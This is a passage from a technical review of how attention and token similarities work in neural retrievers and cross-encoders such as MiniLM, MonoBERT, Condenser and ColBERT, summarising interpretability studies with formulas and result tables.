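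Document length makes these weights harder to interpret. When Lu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to a document, attention from query words to document words rose while the relevance score fell. The matching weights mix several signals, which the rest of the model has to separate. Even in a head that detects matches, more attention to a document does not always mean a higher score.

The later layers move the result to [CLS] in two steps. First, in heads 8.10 and 9.11, all the query tokens attend to one or two of the rarer query words. Then, in four heads in layer 10, [CLS] collects the evidence about the document from the query tokens, which already contain it. In head 10.1, the weight [CLS] gives a query word correlates with the word's IDF (0.88), while head 10.10 attends mainly to the more common words. Someone who looked only for lines from [CLS] to document words would miss this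 route.

Lu and colleagues found information about word rarity outside the attention heads, in the embedding matrix, the table that holds each token's starting vector. One direction in the matrix had a correlation of −0.71 with inverse document frequency (IDF), a measure of how rare a word is. When they changed a word's value in that direction, the scores of documents that repeated the word mostly rose or fell as expected.

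To test the whole account, they predicted the cross-encoder's score with a formula of this form:

$$\hat{s}(q,d) = \sum_i \left(\alpha_i u_i + \beta_i m_i + \gamma_i u_i m_i\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the attention from query token $i$ to all document tokens, summed over the thirteen heads with a fitted weight for each. The token's rarity, $u_i$, is estimated from the embedding matrix, and the coefficients $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ come from a linear regression. The product $u_i m_i$ corresponds to BM25's combination of rarity and word count. Across 12 datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the cross-encoder's scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. They ranked documents slightly less well than the cross-encoder, averaging 0.45 against 0.51 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards placing the most relevant documents near the top of the first ten. The account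 leaves out the feed-forward layers, which Lu and colleagues did not analyse.

Lu and colleagues also offer a way to reconcile two earlier results. Qiao and colleagues found that the model focuses on document words that match the query, which suggests that it processes the document in light of the query. Zhan and colleagues found that document vectors hardly depend on the query. According to Lu and colleagues, document words first take part in matching, and the middle and later layers then transfer the result to the query tokens.

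### From same-word to semantic matching

In *Understanding Matching Mechanisms in Cross-Encoders*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2025) studied MonoBERT, the kind of cross-encoder that Nogueira and Cho introduced. They divided the input into five parts ([CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the document and the second [SEP]) and set the attention weights from one part to another to zero. The intact model scored 0.81 on nDCG@10, and a random ranking of the documents would have scored 0.48.

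Stopping query words from attending to document words lowered the score only to 0.80, and blocking the opposite direction lowered it to 0.79. Neither drop was statistically significant. Stopping document words from attending to each other lowered the score much more, to 0.67. The model can probably compare the texts in more than one way, so blocking one has little effect. An attention map may therefore show a real link between a query word and a document word even though removing that link would barely change the score.

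In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) extended the work to three models: the MiniLM cross-encoder that Lu and colleagues had used, and a base and a large version of MonoBERT. The in-domain data came from four years of the TREC Deep Learning track, a public evaluation with 226 queries on MS MARCO passages and careful human judgements. The out-of-domain data came from six other collections covering finance, medicine, news and general questions.

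For each query they compared relevant passages with two kinds of non-relevant ones. "Hard negatives" are passages that a search engine had found but that are not relevant, and "easy negatives" are random passages. For each head $h$, they took every query token's largest attention weight to any document token and averaged the results over the $n$ query tokens:

$$M_h(q,d) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j a^h_{ij}$$

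They then subtracted the value for a non-relevant passage from the value for a relevant one and did the same for attention from the document to the query. A large positive difference suggests the head responds to matches that matter for relevance.

All three models have a few heads with large differences, and most of these heads behave similarly in and out of domain. To see what kind of match each head detects, Vast and colleagues measured how much of its attention between the texts went to an identical token. The table gives examples of heads whose attention was also more concentrated when the passage was relevant.

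| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Parameters | Same-word matching | Semantic matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 12 × 12 | 33 million | 4.9, 7.9 | 9.2 |
| MonoBERT-base | 12 × 12 | 110 million | 3.0, 4.3 | 8.2, 9.9 |
| MonoBERT-large | 24 × 16 | 340 million | 11.13, 15.13 | 15.9, 17.9 |

Same-word matching tends to occur in earlier layers than semantic matching, which makes sense because a token's vector needs to absorb some context before the model can compare meanings. "Semantic" is used loosely here to cover every pair of different tokens, so a singular and its plural count as a semantic match.

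These results seem to conflict with those of Zhan and colleagues, who reported no difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. This is probably because they looked at the overall distribution of attention, in which a few specialised heads would hardly show. The differences also shrink when the irrelevant passages are hard negatives, which often share words with the query. Heads 11.13 and 15.13 of MonoBERT-large then no longer stand out, while the most distinctive heads of the two smaller models are less affected.

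Another limitation is that Vast and colleagues counted a passage as relevant or non-relevant only if the model had classified it correctly. The contrast therefore describes heads only in cases where the model was right. A head that responds just as strongly to misleading passages could still look like a reliable detector.

Other evidence also suggests that these heads are important. Vast and colleagues ranked the heads of MiniLM using a separate method that estimates how much each component contributes to the score. Eight of their top ten were among the thirteen matching heads that Lu and colleagues had found by patching.

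The study also suggests how a head comes to attend to the other text. Before the softmax, the raw attention score between a query token and a document token depends on a matrix $W$ that combines the head's query and key matrices. Vast and colleagues split each token's vector into a part common to all queries ($\bar{q}$) or all documents ($\bar{d}$) and a part for the token's own content ($x_i$ or $y_j$). Leaving out the smaller terms and the scaling, the score is roughly

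$$\bar{q}^\top W \bar{d} + x_i^\top W y_j$$

The first term increases attention from query tokens to document tokens in general, and the second increases it for document tokens with similar content. Most, but not all, of the important matching heads fit this description.

### How the evidence reaches [CLS]

In the early and middle layers of all three models, tokens exchange information within each text and between the two texts at the same time. In later layers, most of the important transfers go to the query tokens. The evidence reaches [CLS] last, and blocking all attention from [CLS] to other tokens makes little difference unless the block includes the last few layers. [SEP] appears to be mostly a default target for attention.

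MonoBERT-base is a partial exception. When Vast and colleagues applied each model's final classifier to the [CLS] vector at every layer, the outputs for relevant and non-relevant passages were similar up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but began to separate around layer 3 in MonoBERT-base. The classifier was built for final-layer vectors, so its outputs at earlier layers are only a rough guide. MiniLM seems to refine evidence of relevance in the query and document tokens and move it to [CLS] within a few layers, while MonoBERT-large moves rawer information over more layers and refines it in [CLS].

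Unlike the MonoBERT models, MiniLM may detect signs that a passage is not relevant. Some of its heads, such as 3.8 and 9.9, attend more strongly between the texts when the passage is non-relevant, and they do not favour identical words. In another test, the researchers blocked all attention except the weight that [CLS] gives itself and raised that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with it (a correlation of 0.92), as if the model treated a passage as relevant unless it detected evidence against it. Neither MonoBERT model showed such a steady rise.

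This last test used a single query and one unrelated passage, and blocking nearly all attention puts a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Lu and colleagues had shown that adding a query word raises the score in the same MiniLM model, so positive evidence clearly counts as well. The idea is interesting but needs testing on many query-passage pairs with milder interventions.

### Ranking by attention alone

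Some systems rank documents directly by the attention weights of large language models. They put all the candidate documents and then the query into one prompt, and score each document by the attention that the query tokens give to its tokens. In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several such methods, using Qwen3-4B to re-order 40 documents found by BM25. Over 11 datasets, BM25's order averaged an nDCG@10 of 38.8 on a 0–100 scale. ICR, the first of these methods, adds up attention over all heads and reached 40.1. CoRe, which selects heads that separate relevant from irrelevant documents, reached 44.3. HeadRank reached 46.7, but it trains the heads to rank, so its result is weaker evidence about ordinary attention. Attention between texts that share an input can evidently carry a relevance signal, and choosing the right heads makes it much stronger. However, Tian, Mo and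 colleagues (2026) note in *ReAttn* that the signal concentrates on a few tokens and can favour irrelevant documents that resemble the query in wording.

### What carries over to retrievers

Findings about processing within one text suggest reasonable hypotheses about a retriever. A head in a dual encoder could link repeated occurrences of a word in a document and so help to count them. [CLS] could give more weight to rare words, since the embedding matrix may already contain information about rarity. [CLS] could also gather most of its information in the last layers, at least in retrievers with [CLS] pooling. This is less necessary in ColBERT and mean-pooled models, which do not rely on [CLS] alone.

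The warnings also apply to retrievers, which may give full stops and stop words a lot of attention that has no effect on the score. Retrievers may well share the preference for the beginning of a passage too, especially as DPR attends more to the first sentence. Each of these ideas needs a test on the retriever itself. For instance, a researcher could reverse the order of a document's sentences, encode it again, and compare the two versions' scores for the same query.

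Findings that depend on attention between the query and the document cannot carry over to a dual encoder or ColBERT. The difference between $M_h$ for relevant and non-relevant passages is undefined for these models because the weights in the formula do not exist. A document's attention maps are also the same for every query, so no head can become more active because the document suits a particular query. Without attention between the texts, query tokens cannot receive information from the document, and no head can detect a mismatch between the two texts as heads in MiniLM do.

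Head numbers do not carry over between models either. The same-word heads are in different positions in all three cross-encoders, although two of the models have the same number of layers and heads. That head 4.9 matches words in MiniLM is therefore no reason to look for a word-matching head at 4.9 in a retriever.

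## What do attention maps show about how [CLS] summarises a text?

DPR and TAS-B compute their scores from the final [CLS] vectors alone, so the [CLS] row is the natural part of their attention maps to inspect. It contains the weights that [CLS] gives to each token. These rows have clear patterns, such as higher weights at the beginning of a text, but few studies have tested whether the patterns affect retrieval.

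### Which weights reach the output

For the 13-token snowfall document, the last layer of BERT-base computes 12 × 169 = 2,028 attention weights. Only the 156 weights in the twelve [CLS] rows can affect the document's vector. The other 1,872 help form the final vectors of the other tokens, which a [CLS]-pooled retriever discards.

In earlier layers every row can matter, because tokens exchange information before [CLS] collects it. If "snowfall" takes in information about "nyc" in layer 5 and [CLS] attends to "snowfall" in layer 11, the last [CLS] row shows only the second step. The row also leaves out what [CLS] already contains. Ignoring normalisation, the attention step in the last layer computes

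$$x'_{\text{CLS}} = x_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_h W^O_h \sum_j a^h_{\text{CLS},j}\, v^h_j$$

where $x_{\text{CLS}}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below and $W^O_h$ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head $h$. If a last-layer row gives most of its weight to [SEP], the summary may simply have been nearly complete by then.

[CLS] collects information from other tokens through its row of the attention map, which is easy to confuse with its column, the attention that other tokens give to [CLS]. *JTCSE* (2025) reports that in deeper layers BERT-like models focus on [SEP] or final punctuation instead of [CLS], and treats this as harmful under [CLS] pooling. But [CLS] can still collect information when other tokens give it little attention, and in the last layer their attention to [CLS] has no effect on the pooled output.

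### Mean pooling needs a different reading

Under mean pooling, all the last-layer rows count equally, and [CLS] is just one token among 13. Averaging one head's outputs over $n$ tokens gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i = \sum_j \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij}\Big) v_j$$

so the weight on each value vector is the average of its column. In the invented map of the snowfall query, the [CLS] row gave 0.40 to "snowfall" and 0.10 to [SEP]. The column averages are 0.32 and 0.33. Someone reading the [CLS] row would pick out "snowfall", although under mean pooling this head gives [SEP] slightly more weight. Column averages are themselves only a rough guide, because each token still passes through normalisation and a feed-forward layer before the final averaging.

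The pooling rule used in training also affects the [CLS] row. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, trained RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical, once with each pooling rule. With [CLS] pooling, the entropy of [CLS] attention rose sharply in the last three layers, meaning the token spread its attention more widely. With mean pooling, the entropy changed little, and in the last layer it fell. The task was classification, but a mean-pooled retriever has no obvious need for an informative [CLS] row either. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied a mean-pooled retriever and examined the attention rows of the gendered words instead.

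[CLS]-pooled and mean-pooled retrievers also differ outside attention. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, found that training the [CLS]-pooled retriever DPR activated more neurons in the intermediate part of BERT's feed-forward layers, while the mean-pooled retriever Contriever had fewer active neurons there than plain BERT. The two retrievers were also trained differently, so pooling may not be the whole reason, and Yao and colleagues doubt that their measure of activity is reliable for retrievers.

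### Condenser

*Condenser* (Gao and Callan, 2021) makes the best-known argument linking [CLS] attention to retrieval. Gao and Callan wanted to explain why dual encoders are harder to train than cross-encoders built on the same BERT. They build on *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), which found that [CLS] attends much like any other token in most layers and unusually broadly in the last. They add that other tokens attend little to [CLS] in the middle layers, and call it "dormant" there. They argue that a good dual encoder should collect information in [CLS] through all its layers, and that much of fine-tuning is wasted on rearranging BERT's attention.

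Condenser is a way of pre-training BERT that forces [CLS] to do more work. It divides the 12 layers into six early and six late ones and adds a temporary two-layer head on top (a small network, unrelated to attention heads). The head receives the [CLS] vector from the late layers but the other tokens' vectors from the early layers:

$$[h^{\text{cd}}_{\text{cls}};\, h^{\text{cd}}] = \text{Head}([h^{\text{late}}_{\text{cls}};\, h^{\text{early}}])$$

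The head then predicts the masked words. It receives information from the late layers only through [CLS], so this task trains [CLS] to summarise the text. The early vectors supply local detail such as grammar, so [CLS] can represent the overall meaning instead.

Gao and Callan started from BERT's published weights and trained for eight epochs on the same kind of data, Wikipedia and books. Because the new head started with random weights and could have damaged the rest of the network, they also kept the ordinary word-prediction loss on the late layers. They then removed the head, leaving exactly BERT's architecture, and fine-tuned the network as a retriever.

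They compared it with plain BERT and with a model pre-trained on the inverse cloze task (ICT), which teaches a retriever to match a piece of a passage with the whole passage. The Natural Questions figures below are percentages of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages, and the MS MARCO figures are MRR@10.

| Starting model | Natural Questions, 1,000 examples | Natural Questions, all | MS MARCO, 1,000 examples | MS MARCO, all |
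|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.6 | 78.4 | 0.156 | 0.309 |
| ICT | 72.9 | 80.9 | 0.175 | 0.307 |
| Condenser | 72.7 | 80.1 | 0.192 | 0.338 |

Condenser beats BERT on Natural Questions by 6.1 points with 1,000 training examples, but by only 1.7 points with the full set of about 60,000. This is expected under the diagnosis, since more data gives fine-tuning more opportunity to repair BERT's attention. On MS MARCO the gap narrows less, from 0.036 to 0.029, even though the full training set has about half a million queries.

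Gao and Callan then measured the entropy of [CLS] attention in every layer, averaged over all heads and 1,000 Wikipedia sections. Fine-tuning changed BERT's entropy profile drastically. It changed ICT and Condenser much less, mainly by broadening their attention in later layers. Gao and Callan conclude that both models had "structural readiness", an attention structure suited to a dual encoder, before fine-tuning, although they acquired it in very different ways.

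### Is attention the reason Condenser works?

These results fit the diagnosis, but they do not show that attention is the cause. Condenser's training changes every weight in the network, including the value matrices and the feed-forward layers. This training might help mainly because [CLS] learns to hold more useful content, with the attention changing as a side effect. Condenser also had eight more epochs of training than the BERT it was compared with. A fairer control would give BERT the same extra training without the temporary head.

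The ICT results also fit the theory poorly. ICT's attention changed little during fine-tuning, but with all the MS MARCO data its MRR@10 was no better than BERT's, though it was slightly ahead on two other measures. A stable attention profile is evidently not enough for a large gain.

Gao and Callan also tested whether the models could tell if two sentences came from the same section of a Wikipedia article. After 1,000 training examples, BERT had an accuracy of 0.72 and Condenser 0.73, and both reached 0.80 on the full data. Gao and Callan point out that this task closely resembles BERT's next-sentence training. If so, a supposedly dormant [CLS] can work well when pre-training has taught it what the task requires.

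Entropy is a limited measure because it does not depend on which tokens get the attention. A head that attends equally to ten full stops has the same entropy as one that attends equally to ten names. Averaging over heads can also hide a few specialised heads.

### Rare words in the [CLS] row

A summary for search should probably emphasise rare words, which have high inverse document frequency (IDF), as BM25 does. The head-by-head results in *Finding Inverse Document Frequency Information in BERT* are mixed. The table gives the average correlation between last-layer [CLS] weights and IDF on MS MARCO queries for plain BERT, a fine-tuned ColBERT, and a ColBERT trained by prefix-tuning, which trains only a small number of added parameters. Heads are numbered from 0 here, so 11.7 is the study's "Head 8".

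| Head | Plain BERT | Fine-tuned ColBERT | Prefix-tuned ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0 | −0.209 | −0.336 | 0.114 |
| 11.1 | −0.137 | −0.547 | −0.470 |
| 11.2 | −0.322 | −0.590 | −0.516 |
| 11.3 | −0.318 | −0.506 | −0.498 |
| 11.4 | −0.326 | −0.546 | −0.430 |
| 11.5 | 0.059 | 0.126 | 0.340 |
| 11.6 | −0.343 | −0.550 | −0.445 |
| 11.7 | 0.078 | 0.440 | 0.531 |
| 11.8 | −0.278 | 0.513 | 0.501 |
| 11.9 | −0.351 | −0.469 | −0.524 |
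| 11.10 | −0.252 | −0.552 | −0.350 |
| 11.11 | −0.051 | 0.136 | −0.154 |

Only heads 11.7 and 11.8 clearly favour rare words in both ColBERTs. Eight of the twelve heads in each ColBERT favour common words, many of them more strongly than before training. The average correlation across the twelve heads goes from −0.20 in plain BERT to −0.24 in the fine-tuned ColBERT. Someone who plotted only head 11.8 would therefore conclude that training taught [CLS] to attend to rare words, the opposite of what the average might suggest.

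The researchers caution that even a correlation of 0.5 does not show that the head computes rarity or that the retriever uses it. Rare words are also more often names and nouns, so the head could be responding to the type of word. BERT's vectors do contain information about IDF. A simple linear model could predict it from the starting vectors with a correlation of 0.97, and from the last layer of plain BERT with 0.80. But when the researchers tried a few ways of using IDF to guide fine-tuning, none improved the ranking.

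Another limitation is that these figures come from ColBERT, where the final [CLS] vector is only one of the 32 query vectors in the MaxSim sum, so they are weak evidence about a retriever like TAS-B, which compares a query and a passage using only their [CLS] vectors.

Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words*, provide stronger evidence that training can make an encoder emphasise informative words. They used attribution, which estimates each word's effect on the output vector through the whole network. They measured a word's informativeness by how much its presence changes which other words are likely in the sentence. In BERT with [CLS] pooling, informativeness explained none of the variation in word importance before training and 32% after one common form of training. In mean-pooled BERT, it explained 24%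 before training and 23% afterwards, although the emphasis on informative words became about twice as strong. Kurita and colleagues studied general sentence encoders and note that their findings do not cover retrievers.

### Position, and what happens when the row changes

Recent work has concentrated on long documents. In *LMK > CLS*, Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) found that last-layer [CLS] attention in mmBERT, a newer multilingual encoder, was concentrated on early tokens. Training on longer texts reduced the effect but did not remove it. They attribute it partly to rotary position embeddings, which tend to weaken attention between distant tokens. The original BERT encodes positions differently, so this explanation does not apply to it directly. Some newer encoders, such as ModernBERT, also let tokens attend to the whole text only in certain layers. In the other layers, [CLS] cannot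 attend to the end of a long document, so the missing attention there is a result of the architecture and not something the model learned.

In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) compared [CLS] attention rows with what the document vector contains. They joined several Wikipedia articles in every possible order and measured the combined vector's similarity to each article's own vector. The [CLS]-pooled model gte-multilingual-base favoured the first article, and its [CLS] row favoured the first block of text. The match was only partial, however. With three articles, the row was front-loaded in both English and Hindi, but similarity dropped from the first article to the second by 0.05 in English and by 0.49 in Hindi.

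The jina-v3 model also favoured the first article, although it forms its output by averaging token vectors (mean pooling) rather than from a [CLS] row. When the model read the articles together instead of separately, word vectors changed more in the later articles. Position bias can therefore arise among the ordinary tokens, where the [CLS] row would not reveal it.

To find out whether the row itself matters, Schuhmacher and colleagues changed it while the model was running. They divided the text into blocks and gave each block the same total attention from [CLS], keeping the proportions within each block. The bias fell. Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, then tested the effect on search, using questions about the beginning, middle or end of passages of 500 to 1,024 words. They added a strength setting $\lambda$:

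$$\hat{a}_k = \lambda\, a^{\text{cal}}_k + (1-\lambda)\, a_k$$

$a_k$ is the original weight on token $k$, and $a^{\text{cal}}_k$ is the evened-out weight. The table shows nDCG@10, multiplied by 100, with only the last-layer row fully evened out and the pooling token's weight on itself unchanged.

| Model | Last-layer row | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-multilingual-base | original | 87.2 | 78.0 | 72.2 |
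| gte-multilingual-base | evened out | 85.7 | 80.4 | 75.2 |
| bge-m3 | original | 88.8 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| bge-m3 | evened out | 87.2 | 80.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | original | 88.5 | 78.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | evened out | 87.9 | 78.0 | 64.2 |

In the two [CLS]-pooled models, moving attention towards later text improved retrieval of later text. This is much better evidence than a correlation, because only the attention row changed. However, about 70% of the gap between beginning and end remained in gte-multilingual-base and 75% in bge-m3, so attention accounts for only a minority of the bias. The experiment also used blocks of 128 tokens, so it does not show that the most heavily weighted word within a block matters most.

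Qwen3-Embedding is a 28-layer text-generating model that pools its last token. Changing its last row did not help, but a half-strength change to its last 14 layers raised the score for the end of passages from 65.6 to 75.1. The last row feeds the output directly in this model too, but most of the relevant information seems to have arrived earlier.

Michail and colleagues also found that the pooling token gives itself much more attention in gte-multilingual-base than in bge-m3. The share is 0.80 to 0.89 in the middle layers of gte-multilingual-base, but stays below 0.11 throughout the second half of bge-m3. Yet the two models retrieve about equally well on this test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good dual encoder must gather information actively in every layer, although even the small share of attention left for other tokens could carry useful information.

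### Claims that a [CLS] map supports

A set of [CLS] maps can support a descriptive claim about a particular model and kind of text, for example that head 11.8 of the fine-tuned ColBERT tends to give rarer query words more weight. Researchers can also use the maps to compare heads, positions in a text, or the same model before and after training. Entropy comparisons should use the same texts, because attention can spread over more tokens in a longer text.

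Comparisons between models need more care because the weight [CLS] places on itself can differ. Suppose two models both give "snowfall" a weight of 0.05. If the weight of [CLS] on itself is 0.85 in one model and 0.10 in the other, "snowfall" gets a third of the remaining attention in the first and about 6% in the second. Reporting the weights on [CLS] and [SEP] separately, and then each word's share of the rest, shows this difference.

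## What can be seen inside a late-interaction retriever such as ColBERT?

A reader can inspect both the attention maps inside ColBERT's encoder and a table of similarities between query tokens and document tokens. People often confuse the two because both are grids of numbers with tokens along the sides. ColBERT computes its score from the similarity table alone, and the table shows exactly how much each query token adds to the score.

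### Attention maps and the similarity table

For the snowfall pair, a ColBERT built on BERT-base produces 288 attention maps but one similarity table, with 32 rows for the query and 13 columns for the document. The table changes with the query, unlike the document's attention maps.

The rows of the similarity table also have no fixed sum, whereas each row of an attention map sums to 1. A query token that matches nothing in the document has low values across its row.

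Attention affects the table only by shaping the token vectors. *ColBERT-Att* adds attention weights to MaxSim, but this made little difference on MS MARCO, where the share of relevant passages found in the first 100 results rose from 91.36% to 91.54%.

The field's use of the word "attention" adds to the confusion. *An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning for Late-interaction Models* describes an "attention" method for deciding which document vectors to delete from an index. The method multiplies the document's final token vectors with each other and applies a softmax. This gives similarities between tokens in the same document, which BERT's attention heads don't use.

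### How MaxSim divides the score

The table below shows invented similarities between the three query words and six of the document's tokens. The highest value in each row is in bold, and the document's other tokens are assumed to have lower similarities.

| Query token | average | snowfall | 75 | cm | year | nyc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average | **0.83** | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
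| snowfall | 0.49 | **0.94** | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| nyc | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 | **0.96** |

These three rows add 0.83 + 0.94 + 0.96 = 2.73 to the score, and each of the other 29 query vectors adds its own maximum. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) states that the score "decomposes additively across query tokens". The score also splits exactly among document tokens, because each maximum comes from one of them. Here the document's "nyc" contributes 0.96 and "75" contributes nothing, although 75 cm is the answer.

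A word's contribution differs from the amount the score would lose without it. If the "snowfall" column were removed, the best match for the query word "snowfall" would be "cm" at 0.57, so the total would fall by 0.37 rather than 0.94. Deleting the word from the text could change the score by a different amount, because BERT would compute new vectors for all the other tokens.

A large contribution also does not explain why one document ranks above another. Suppose a document about average rainfall in New York has maxima of 0.84, 0.71 and 0.96 for the same three query words, which total 2.51. The snowfall document scores 0.22 higher. The "snowfall" row accounts for 0.23 of this difference, "average" for −0.01 and "nyc" for nothing, even though "nyc" makes the largest contribution to both scores.

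### Heatmaps that add up similarities

Some tools colour each part of a document by its similarity to the whole query. *Interpretability*, a page in the documentation of the Python library Sentence Transformers, describes such a tool for retrievers that apply MaxSim to images, treating each image patch like a document token. By default, the tool sums each patch's similarities to all query tokens. The documentation warns that the result is not an attribution of the MaxSim score, which uses only the most similar patch for each query token.

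The invented table shows how far apart the two can be:

| | average | snowfall | 75 | cm | year | nyc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed similarities | 1.50 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.96 | 1.50 | 7.87 |
| Contribution to MaxSim | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.73 |

"75" contributes nothing to these three rows, but in a summed heatmap it would be about two-thirds as bright as "average". This might wrongly reassure a reader who knows that 75 cm is the answer.

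The tool can also draw one heatmap per query token. These heatmaps reflect the score more closely, provided that the reader looks only at the brightest spot in each. By default, each heatmap scales its colours to its own range of values, so a query token whose best match is 0.40 can look as successful as one whose best match is 0.95. The documentation recommends a shared range for comparing tokens.

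The similarities that MaxSim ignores might still contain useful information. In *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, Edy, Conti and Macé (2026) looked for it in 201 searches where a recent ColBERT model had not ranked the relevant document in the top ten. They sorted each document's similarities from high to low and compared relevant documents with irrelevant ones. In one dataset, the relevant documents had higher similarities beyond the first few tokens, but the pattern did not hold on average across all 13 datasets.

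### Exact and soft matches

*A White Box Analysis of ColBERT* used ColBERT's additive score to find which query words matter and which need an exact match. In the experiments, ColBERT re-ordered up to 1,000 passages that BM25 had found for each of 400 queries from the TREC Deep Learning track.

One study measured a word's importance by leaving its rows out of ColBERT's scoring sum, ranking the passages again, and comparing the old and new orders with a rank correlation that gives more weight to the top of the list. A value near 1 means the word hardly mattered. For the query "the symptoms of shingles", the values were 0.94 for "the", 0.87 for "symptoms", 0.93 for "of" and 0.88 for "shingles". Across all words, the correlation between this value and IDF was −0.4, so rarer words tended to matter more, though the relationship was loose.

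The link was less direct for the rarest words. One explanation the researchers offer is that another query token can carry the same meaning. In the shingles query, "of" mostly matched the word "shingles" in the passages, so leaving out the "shingles" row did not remove all the query's information about shingles.

For exact matching, the researchers compared a query token's maximum similarity in passages where it matched itself with its maximum where it matched something else:

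$$\Delta_{ES}(t) = \overline{C}_{\text{exact}}(t) - \overline{C}_{\text{soft}}(t)$$

$\overline{C}$ is the average maximum for token $t$ in each group of passages. A large difference means that ColBERT gives the exact word a much higher score than any substitute. In "causes of left ventricular hypertrophy", the difference was 0.11 for "of", 0.35 for "causes", 0.64 for "left", 1.14 for "ventricular" and 1.62 for "hypertrophy". The correlation between this difference and IDF was 0.667. Plain BERT already showed the effect, and fine-tuning strengthened it for rare words. However, the researchers summed the differences over all the pieces of a word, and BERT splits rare words more often, so part of the correlation may reflect the number of pieces.

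Splitting words into pieces also affects how people read the table. *Introducing Neural Bag of Whole-Words with ColBERTer* gives the example query "does doxycycline contain sulfa". BERT cuts "doxycycline" into five pieces and "sulfa" into two, so the drug's name has five rows in ordinary ColBERT. ColBERTer merges the pieces into whole words before matching, so its example display has one number per word: 14.2 for "sulfa", 12.9 for "doxycycline" and 6.6 for "containing".

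*An Analysis on Matching Mechanisms and Token Pruning* recorded which document tokens supplied the maxima, and how much they added to the score, for relevant pairs from the MS MARCO training data. Tokens that also occurred in the query supplied 69.1% of the score, and stop words supplied 25.7%. The first tenth of each passage supplied 34.3% of the score, and the last tenth supplied 2.4%.

They suggest that writers tend to put important words first. Their figures cannot distinguish this from a model bias toward early tokens. The first tenth also supplied 34.4% of the maxima, almost the same as its share of the score. Early tokens therefore contributed more because they supplied the maximum more often, and their maxima were no higher than those from later tokens.

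Wang, Macdonald and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Dense Multi-Representation Retrieval Models*, measured soft matching more strictly, by comparing each query token with the document token it matched. In ColBERT's top ten passages, matches between different tokens supplied about 39% of the score from query words. The pruning study's figure for tokens absent from the query is lower, at 30.9%. The two studies used different passages and also counted differently. If "of" in the query matches "shingles" in the passage, Wang and colleagues count a soft match, but in the pruning study it does not count as one because "shingles" also occurs in the query.

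They then ranked passages using only one kind of match at a time. The table shows nDCG@10 for re-ranking BM25's results on the TREC track's 2020 queries. ColRoBERTa has the same design as ColBERT but is built on RoBERTa.

| Matches in the sum | ColBERT | ColRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Exact matches of query words | 0.527 | 0.397 |
| Soft matches of query words | 0.139 | 0.261 |
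| Special tokens only | 0.519 | 0.635 |

BM25 alone scored 0.494. Soft matches are therefore almost useless on their own, although the full model scores best with all three kinds of match. ColRoBERTa relies more on soft matches, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to its case-sensitive tokenizer. The tokenizer keeps "casualties" whole but splits "Casualties" into three pieces, so the same word may not match exactly when its capitalisation differs.

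The last row most complicates the reading of the similarity table, because special tokens alone ranked passages slightly better than BM25 did and nearly as well as all the exact word matches. Yet the white-box analysis used a ColBERT without [Q], [D] and [MASK], and the pruning study left special tokens out of its figures. The white-box model lost little accuracy without those tokens (an MRR@10 of 0.343 against 0.349), but it would have only 5 of the 32 rows in the snowfall table.

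### What the special tokens do

Khattab and Zaharia intended the [MASK] padding to let ColBERT add new terms to a query or change the weight of existing ones. Later work mostly supports the second purpose. In *ColBERT's [MASK]-based Query Augmentation*, Giacalone and Zanibbi (2024) tested ColBERTv2, a version with improved training, on 99 queries from the TREC track. They replaced every [MASK] vector with a copy of the nearest query-word vector. nDCG@10 fell from 0.749 to 0.741, which was not a significant change, whereas the ranking should have become much worse if [MASK] supplied new terms. A small loss over the first 1,000 results, from 0.712 to 0.702, was significant, so the [MASK] vectors are not quite copies of query-word vectors.

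[MASK] therefore works largely as a system of votes. As an invented example, suppose that of the 26 [MASK] vectors in the snowfall query, 13 are copies of "snowfall", 9 of "nyc" and 4 of "average". With the originals, the three words count 14, 10 and 5 times, and they contribute

$$14 \times 0.94 + 10 \times 0.96 + 5 \times 0.83 = 26.91$$

"Snowfall" now accounts for 49% of this sum, "nyc" for 36% and "average" for 15%. In the three-row table, their shares were 34%, 35% and 30%. So a table that leaves out the [MASK] rows can hide most of the weighting, including the part that resembles IDF.

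Giacalone and Zanibbi also varied the number of [MASK] tokens from 0 to 96. Performance was worse with a few than with none. It then rose sharply from 4 to about 24, where the average query reaches the 32 tokens used in training, and stayed roughly level afterwards. Incomplete padding can apparently distort the weights, so a visualisation of a ColBERT query needs the full padding.

Word order also affects how the query's vectors match the document. When the researchers reordered queries, for example from "what is love" to "love is what", the [MASK] and [Q] vectors changed much more than those of [CLS], [SEP] and the query words. The researchers suspect that [Q] also adds weight to particular words.

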